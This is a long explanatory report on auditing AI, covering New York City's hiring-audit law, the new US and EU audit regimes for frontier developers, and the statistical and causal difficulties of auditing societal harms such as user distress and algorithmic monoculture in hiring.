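In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office examines how public bodies perform, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review.

City officials examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The companies had posted the audits on their websites, so lack of access can't explain the difference. The city officials hadn't used their agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

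The city otherwise relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the 311 hotline never reached the right department. Even with a perfect hotline, few applicants would know enough to complain. They would have to know that an employer had used a tool, that the law covered it and that the audit was missing, and only the employer knows how much weight it gave the tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. Applicants also can't sue under Local Law 144 themselves.

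Enforcement has probably become more serious since then. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine was stressing the enforcement of existing laws at the time of a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026.

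Hiring tools are only one of Levine's priorities, alongside personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A better-staffed agency should catch more faults in published audits, but employers that publish nothing are a harder problem. Wright and colleagues say Local Law 144 itself gives the city no power to look for unaudited tools. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale, but an official still needs some reason to pick one employer with no published audit out of thousands.

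### The case for the law

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". This is a fair defence of the law, which had no model to copy. Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. The law produced some and created paid work for people who could calculate them.

The law also changed practices inside some companies. Auditors described clients who at first denied that their tools could be biased, but later kept proper records and let more staff question how the company used AI. Several auditors sold further advice on the responsible use of AI, and two said this paid better than helping with audits. This advice may well do more good than a table of ratios, but selling it also gives auditors a reason to stay friendly with their clients.

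At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which the law doesn't require employers to measure. The published audits are too few and too selective to show a trend, so nobody can yet say whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

Most of the faults look fixable. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and that all the audits be collected in one public repository. Groves and colleagues suggest giving developers duties too, and want clear standards for auditors and better access to data.

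A pass mark is more contentious. Wright and colleagues think a minimum ratio would improve the law even if the number were arbitrary. It would give employers a reason to replace a bad tool, but also a reason to aim just above the line. Lawmakers could instead protect employers from lawsuits over results they publish, which would encourage honesty but hurt applicants with a good case. Either way, the law would first need to stop employers from deciding for themselves whether it covers them. Otherwise, a pass mark would give an employer with a ratio of 0.6 another reason to decide that it was exempt.

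## What do the new laws and pledges ask of frontier developers' auditors?

New York City let employers decide whether its audit law applied to them. Frontier developers have less discretion, because most of the rules for them use computing power, revenue and spending to determine who is covered. These rules differ much more in what the auditor must judge, who may do the audit and what happens after a bad report.

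Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte in July 2026, would require a yearly compliance audit for large developers. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that judges whether a developer's risk controls are good enough. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary pledge by six companies. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable models.

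| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | White House accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in three years | Six signatories | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
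| **What is judged** | Compliance with the Act's framework rules | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether risk controls are adequate | Whether controls work as intended | What the model does in tests |
| **Who may do it** | Anyone with demonstrated competence | Anyone with demonstrated competence | Licensed IVOs | Not defined | Qualified outside evaluators |
| **Independence** | No financial interest either way, no fees tied to results | No financial interest either way, no fees tied to results | Proven independence from the AI industry, details left to later rules | "Independent", not defined | Independent of the developer |
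| **Access** | Required by the Act | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably needed | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably needed | Not specified | Enough to test the model |
| **Publication** | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report, full version to government | No stated duty | Report to the EU's AI Office, public summary where needed |
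| **Consequences** | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines up to $1 million a day | Fines up to $1 million a day, possible emergency order | None set | Fines under the AI Act |
| **Status** | Law, audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary code backed by a binding law |

Revenue thresholds can leave out dangerous developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI in three years and earned $3 billion would need a compliance audit but no IVO. If it had earned only $40 million, it would need neither, though its models could be just as capable. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less than 10^26 operations, those models would fall outside the rules.

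### Illinois, and what California and New York leave out

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, sets out the audit rules. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, describe the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

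Morrison Foerster describes the audit as covering only the Act's requirements on frameworks, while Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. Under either reading, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, because the Act requires developers to do so. Under the broader reading, the auditor would also check the developer's other duties, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

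Nobody licenses these auditors, so the developer makes the first judgement about who is competent. The independence rule may also be too narrow. Accountants normally use "financial interest" to mean holdings such as shares and loans. If Illinois interprets the term the same way, an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it aimed to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, but the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of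 AI developers.

The companies may approve of the law partly because its fines are small relative to their revenue. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the audit rule, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The published report could matter more than the fine, since customers and investors will read it and the state attorney general can use it as evidence.

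California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A large developer in California must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which is much easier than submitting to an audit. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

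All three states let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Auditors can check whether a developer did what it promised (a compliance audit) or whether it did enough to control the risk, regardless of what it promised (an adequacy assessment).

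Suppose a framework requires the developer to add safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate in planning a biological attack by more than 25 percentage points. The developer recruits 30 people for a simulated exercise. Of the 15 who use the model, 6 succeed, compared with 3 of the 15 who don't. That is a rise of 20 points, so the developer releases the model without further safeguards.

A compliance auditor would confirm that the developer ran the test, counted correctly and followed its rule. Someone assessing adequacy would object that, with so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a rise of about 50 points. The assessor might also ask why the developer chose 25.

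A developer can also have adequate controls and still cross a line it set itself, as METR thought Anthropic might have done with its July models.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. That shift is an improvement on frameworks that nobody outside the company checks. Compliance is also easier to judge than adequacy, and two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company complies.

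A compliance audit penalises ambitious promises. A developer that runs 10 of the 12 safety tests it promised for the year has broken its framework, while a rival that promised only one and ran it has complied. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a developer that weakened its framework before an audit would have to publish a reason within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework.

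### How a licensed verifier would work

An organisation applying for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Different IVOs could use different methods.

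The IVO's work would follow a cycle:

1. The IVO examines the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only the developer's staff use.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, listing any corrective actions it considers necessary.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about them.
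4. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, along with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time would prevent the developer from negotiating the wording before the government sees it. In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, Anthropic saw the draft first and could have vetoed it. The Under Secretary could also examine redactions that officials consider excessive and order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings. Examining redactions would partly address a problem with METR's November assessment, where no official could judge for readers whether Anthropic had removed too much.

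An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days and, after a fuller finding, for renewable 90-day periods. A company that disobeyed would risk fines of up to $10 million a day.

Much less would happen if the IVO found the controls inadequate but the danger not yet imminent. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would fine a developer for failing to respond to the recommendations but wouldn't directly require the developer to carry them out. Later rules would have to specify when corrective action is required.

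The first adequacy reports could be years away. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to one that can take on a client, but the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence followed in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first reports might not arrive until mid-2029.

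### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

On a simple reading, the IVO would compare expected benefits with expected losses. A model that should produce $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $5 billion a year, so it would pass easily. Many people would still not accept a 1 in 200 chance of such a disaster every year. If a second IVO put the chance at 10%, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year and the model would fail. Nobody has a reliable way to show which estimate is right.

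The test would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were already large enough, it might not require a cheap safeguard that halved the risk. An IVO would need to forecast both disasters and economic benefits, and few safety specialists have experience with the latter. The people who gain from the model may not be those harmed if it goes wrong, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh one group against the other.

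These are serious problems, but a compliance audit avoids them only by leaving the decision to the developer. A better test might set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster and require any further safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes. It would still depend on uncertain estimates, but developers could no longer use a product's popularity to justify a higher risk.

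### A race to the weakest verifier?

The idea of licensed verifiers comes from *regulatory markets*, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark first proposed in 2019 and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy services from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks whether they deliver the outcome. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies accountable to the public.

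The main fear is opinion shopping, in which developers choose the most lenient IVO. Suppose three licensed IVOs would expose 80%, 60% and 30% of serious faults. If every developer hired the third, the system would expose only 30%, and the other two would have to relax their standards or lose business. Licensing prevents this only if the government can tell a weak IVO from a strong one.

Supporters can reply that the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model the IVO had verified lacked adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems. Obsolete methods would also be a ground for revocation.

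This design has some theoretical support. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a game-theory model of a regulatory market. Paying private regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly, because companies adapted to how hard the regulators looked, which discouraged the regulators from improving their methods. The paper recommends paying them unless they miss something they should have found. Revoking the licence of an IVO that misses a failure has a similar effect, though such a model can't show how real companies would behave.

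The threat also has to be credible. If leniency brought an IVO an extra $10 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $60 million, leniency would pay unless the yearly chance of revocation was above one in six. The Under Secretary would have to order repeat assessments regularly, and have staff who could understand the results, rather than wait for disasters to reveal bad verifiers. Even if each of five developers had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be a 60% chance of none in five years.

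Revocation becomes harder if there are only two or three IVOs. Closing one of two might leave several developers with no assessor. In 2005, US prosecutors settled a criminal tax case with KPMG rather than go to trial, by most accounts partly because they feared losing another large auditor so soon after Andersen. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. It could only recommend changes.

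Losing its licence would be the main penalty for an IVO. The bill sets no fines for IVOs and protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small nonprofits may need that protection, but it makes the government's willingness to revoke licences more important.

### Anthropic's draft and the override of state law

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would not license evaluators. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision in court later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker.

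Without licences, new evaluators could start work sooner, and officials wouldn't have to approve methods that experts still disagree about. But the government couldn't punish a lenient evaluator by revoking its licence, and developers would have even more freedom to choose a lenient one.

Both texts would override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Anthropic said its own wording on this point was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

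A single federal rule would spare developers several sets of requirements, but its timing could create a gap in required audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, Illinois would probably lose the power to require its audits before the first one was due, and federal compliance audits would not become compulsory until mid-2028. The Act would still let states regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases, so New York City's hiring law should remain in force.

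### The White House accord

The accord has the loosest terms. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), each company commits to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what these are intended to do, the work is closer to a compliance audit than to an assessment of whether they are adequate. The auditor reports to a committee of independent directors, with no stated duty to publish.

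President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

The dates, listed by Stan, came on 3 December after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should aim to meet by the same date.

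Each auditor could therefore be in place a month before the company has to settle the standards, so one who started on 2 January might have nothing fixed to audit against. The job description has also changed. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which suggests watching the models themselves. The accord calls for checks on the company's controls, so a company could do either and say it had kept its promise.

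Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments or what independence requires, so a firm could, for instance, help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, but the complaint is correct because the accord does not settle any of these points. Desai also accepts that assurance firms need to work with technical evaluators, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

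If the companies keep to the accord's December date, all six will have an outside auditor a year before Illinois can require one. They could make the arrangement much more useful by publishing the auditor's name, contract terms and conclusions.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's code requires evaluations rather than audits. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders test models with *systemic risk*. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

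A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption makes sense for small updates, but the developer first judges whether two models are similar. The second accounts for the shortage of good evaluators, but a developer could also qualify by advertising unattractive terms and waiting for the 20 days to pass.

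The developer includes the evaluators' results in a report to the EU's AI Office, whose staff can question it. The evaluators don't give an opinion on whether the developer obeys the law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act's conformity assessments, by contrast, cover high-risk uses such as hiring.

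Signatories to the code also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to models already on the market, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow set conditions. These commitments, which American law lacks, resemble the safe harbour that researchers requested in 2024.

### Harms that these audits would miss

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both focus on *catastrophic risk*. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The FRONTIER Act adds help with cyber weapons to this list.

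The words "single incident" exclude harms spread across many separate cases. If a chatbot answered questions about medicines for 100 million people and caused one extra death for every 100,000 of them, a thousand people would die, but in separate incidents, and bad advice isn't on the list. An auditor could find the developer fully compliant without looking at the problem. The same is true of biased hiring, emotional dependence on chatbots and the gradual loss of reliable news. The accord's list of risks is similar and covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking.

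The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. For the American instruments on frontier AI, the greatest of these dangers is neglecting the harms that affect people most. They could also protect companies more than the public if a developer used a clean report on catastrophic risk to suggest that its products were safe in general.

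There is a reasonable case for starting audits with catastrophic risks, because catastrophes cannot be undone and a company that caused one might be unable to compensate the victims. A short list of dangers also gives auditors a manageable job. Courts and regulators can deal with slower harms afterwards, but they need evidence that the harm happened and that the AI system caused it, and these audits would not collect that evidence.

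The EU's code is broader. Alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it lists harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people. Signatories must also consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In the United States, audits of everyday harms are more likely to come from laws on particular products. Cooley cites the example of South Carolina's design code for services that children use, which includes third-party audits.

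## Why are harms to society harder to audit than faults in a model?

American laws on frontier AI leave out most everyday harms, and even an auditor who wanted to include them would struggle. One wrong dose from a pharmacy's chatbot is enough to show that the chatbot has a fault. A *societal harm* appears across many people or in an institution, such as a fall in the hiring of young workers or a loss of trust in the news. An auditor could read thousands of a model's answers without seeing any sign of such a harm.

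### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers, each of which takes in more of the system's surroundings:

- *Capability* covers what the system produces, along with its technical parts, such as training data and filters.
- *Human interaction* covers what happens to the people who use the system or see its output.
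- *Systemic impact* covers effects on society, the economy and the environment.

For misinformation, a tester can assess a model's capability by measuring how often it gets facts wrong. Finding out whether anyone believes the errors requires experiments with people, because the answer depends on who is reading and how the product labels its answers. Whether the public ends up worse informed also depends on things outside the product, such as fact-checkers and trusted news sources.

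A good result at one layer can be misleading about the next. Suppose one model gets 10% of its answers wrong and people believe 20% of those errors, while a more accurate model gets 4% wrong and people believe 80% of its errors. The more accurate model leaves people with 3.2 false beliefs per 100 answers, compared with 2 for the less accurate one.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI that existed in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few were at the other two. Coverage was patchy even within the capability layer. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent different groups of people, 17% covered the link between gender and occupation, while many groups had no test at all.

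### Rare harms become large numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each week. That is 12,000 people a week, but an auditor who studied 10,000 users would probably find no cases.

The 3/*n* limit for a clean sample of prompts also applies to users. It is known as the *rule of three* and follows from basic probability. If the true rate of harm is *p*, a randomly chosen user is unharmed with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen users are all unharmed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample so large that a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

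(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a rate of one in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 users with no cases. If one case turned up, the auditor would need about 474,000 users in total with no second case.

Even if an audit found no cases, there could still be almost 12,000 victims a week. To lower that upper limit to 120 a week, the auditor would need to check 30 million users and find no cases.

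Somebody also has to recognise the harm. Nobody can closely read the conversations of 300,000 people, so software would have to pick out suspicious conversations. If it caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, then across all 1.2 billion users it would flag 10,800 real cases and about 1.2 million false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

The rule of three works only for a random sample of real use, and test prompts don't resemble one. Testers choose hard cases, usually write short exchanges, and are rarely ill or desperate. Passing all 300,000 prompts in a benchmark therefore can't show that fewer than one user in 100,000 comes to harm.

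OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how far test results can differ from results in real use. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated model gave the desired kind of response 92% of the time, up from 27%. Bad responses therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real traffic. For conversations about suicide, the drop was about 61% in the test and again 65% in real traffic. Because the gap differs between topics, an auditor couldn't apply a standard correction to the test results. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

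### What only the company can count

In October 2025, OpenAI published a page describing changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The page also gave rare estimates of how many users were in distress. Raicu writes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that these estimates imply large numbers of people when applied to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed.

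| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added to get a total number of people. They also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have got useful help from it.

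An outsider could not have produced the table, because only OpenAI holds the conversations and knows how many people were active that week. Researchers can pose as distressed users and record how ChatGPT responds, and they can collect lawsuits and news reports, but they would still not know how many similar conversations had ended well or gone unreported.

OpenAI also wrote the definitions behind the table. It says its estimates may change materially as it refines its categories and methods, and that later measurements may not be comparable. A narrower definition of "explicit signs" would lower the figure even if users were just as distressed. An auditor with access could ask clinicians to reread a sample of conversations, but only about seven in a random 10,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania, and the clinicians would have to read very private messages.

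### Separating AI from everything else

Counting distressed users is easier than finding out how many of them AI made worse. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 people would show signs of a serious condition in a given week anyway, and using a chatbot raises this to 71. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 110 million people in each of two groups, one with the chatbot and one without. No one can run a randomized trial that keeps 110 million people away from chatbots. If researchers instead compare people who chose to use one with people who didn't, any difference in outcomes could come from differences that already existed between the groups.

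Employment data have the same problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

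This pattern may be an effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The pattern weakens when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI.

Higher interest rates are another possible cause, because they discourage hiring in general. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites an analysis by Tucker that attributes up to a quarter of a similar decline to monetary policy. It also cites a Danish study that found the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

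Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They compared how employment changed for young and older workers in exposed and other industries. Since 2022, employment of young workers in exposed industries has fallen by about 16% relative to the other groups. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed.

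This result seriously challenges the claim that AI caused the decline, but it doesn't rule AI out as a cause. In the earlier periods, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, whereas this time older workers' employment in those industries seems to have held steady or grown. Different causes can also produce similar totals. Meng and Chen conclude that their data don't show whether generative AI contributed to the decline, and that finding out would require records of how individual employers recruit and replace staff.

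Auditing a single developer would be harder still because, even if AI had caused the entire gap, the auditor would have to decide how much of it was due to that company. If the company had never existed, employers might have bought much the same product from a rival. Each developer could then truthfully claim that its own absence would have changed almost nothing, even though the developers' combined effect was large.

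### Harms that no single system causes

Hiring software can also cause harm through the combined decisions of many employers. An applicant who fails one employer's screening test may still get a chance with another, but if both employers use the same supplier, the second test may just repeat the first. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar software an *algorithmic monoculture*.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. They counted an application as a rejection if the software did not recommend the applicant, because an employer with thousands of applications was then unlikely to consider that applicant further.

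On average, the software rejected 42% of applications. If every position rejected applicants at that rate and the decisions were unrelated, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all ten. In the data, 4% of such applicants were. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

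The researchers then calculated how about 1,000 applicants would have scored on 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also limited applicants to jobs connected with those they had actually applied for. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

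An audit of one employer can't detect this, because it has no record of what happened to the applicant elsewhere. An audit of the supplier can also miss bias if it merges all the employers' data, because averages can hide it, as with the engineering and office jobs. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. They point out that New York City's guidance on hiring audits doesn't address this difference between merged and position-level results.

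The evidence that shared software caused the repeated rejections is less conclusive. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' quality, and even unrelated employers tend to reject the same weak candidates. They compared their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large American companies and found no more repeated rejection than chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons employers would agree. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants through several suppliers' software.

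Such data are hard to get. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics did not let the company veto their findings, but the researchers worry that publishing unflattering results will discourage other suppliers from sharing data voluntarily.

### Effects that appear after the audit

Many effects on society take years to develop, far longer than even METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a person who grows lonelier through heavy use of technology. The loneliness may appear only after frequent use and between sessions, so even a complete record of the conversations might not reveal it.

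The decline in young workers' employment was also slow to appear. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline became statistically detectable in their payroll data only in 2024, after accounting for differences between firms. The gap has widened since they first reported it in August 2025. An auditor who examined the labour market in 2023 could have used sound methods and still not detected the decline.

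Waiting for better evidence of a societal harm makes the harm harder to correct. Weidinger and colleagues cite *Collingridge's dilemma*, named after the writer David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can change its direction but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is difficult to change. Software eases the dilemma a little, because a developer can update a chatbot far more easily than a city can move a motorway. But an update can't undo past harm, such as the years a teenager spent confiding in a chatbot instead of friends.

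Delay also weakens the evidence. Suppose a school district adopts an AI tutor for 12-year-olds and wants to know how it affects their exam results at 16. By then the developer may have replaced the model many times, so the results would be for a product that no longer exists. Most children elsewhere may be using similar tools, leaving few non-users for comparison.

Companies' own tests can also lag behind. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, almost three years after it released ChatGPT.

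### Who decides what counts as harm?

Experts disagree even about a single conversation. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians whether a model's response was desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who answered by tossing coins would agree half the time. So if an auditor's panel judged 5% of responses harmful, another equally qualified panel might reach a noticeably different figure.

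Researchers disagree more about effects on society than about faults in a model. Bommasani and colleagues treat repeated rejection as a harm because long unemployment can damage people's health, finances and later chances of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared software is less harmful than this suggests, because it doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose three people apply to two firms that each hire one person. If both firms rank the applicants in the same order, the first firm hires its top choice and the second hires the second-ranked applicant, which leaves one person without a job. One person is also left without a job if the firms use different rankings.

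The argument is correct if the number of jobs is fixed and each firm hires the best applicant still available. It fits less well where software rejects everyone below a fixed score, as Bommasani and colleagues assumed for pymetrics. It also leaves out how long each person spends looking for work. Ten people each unemployed for a month may suffer less than one person unemployed for ten months, although the total is the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that shared software has other drawbacks, such as losing the benefit of several independent judgements. They also see an advantage for auditors, because discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one program than in the combined effect of many.

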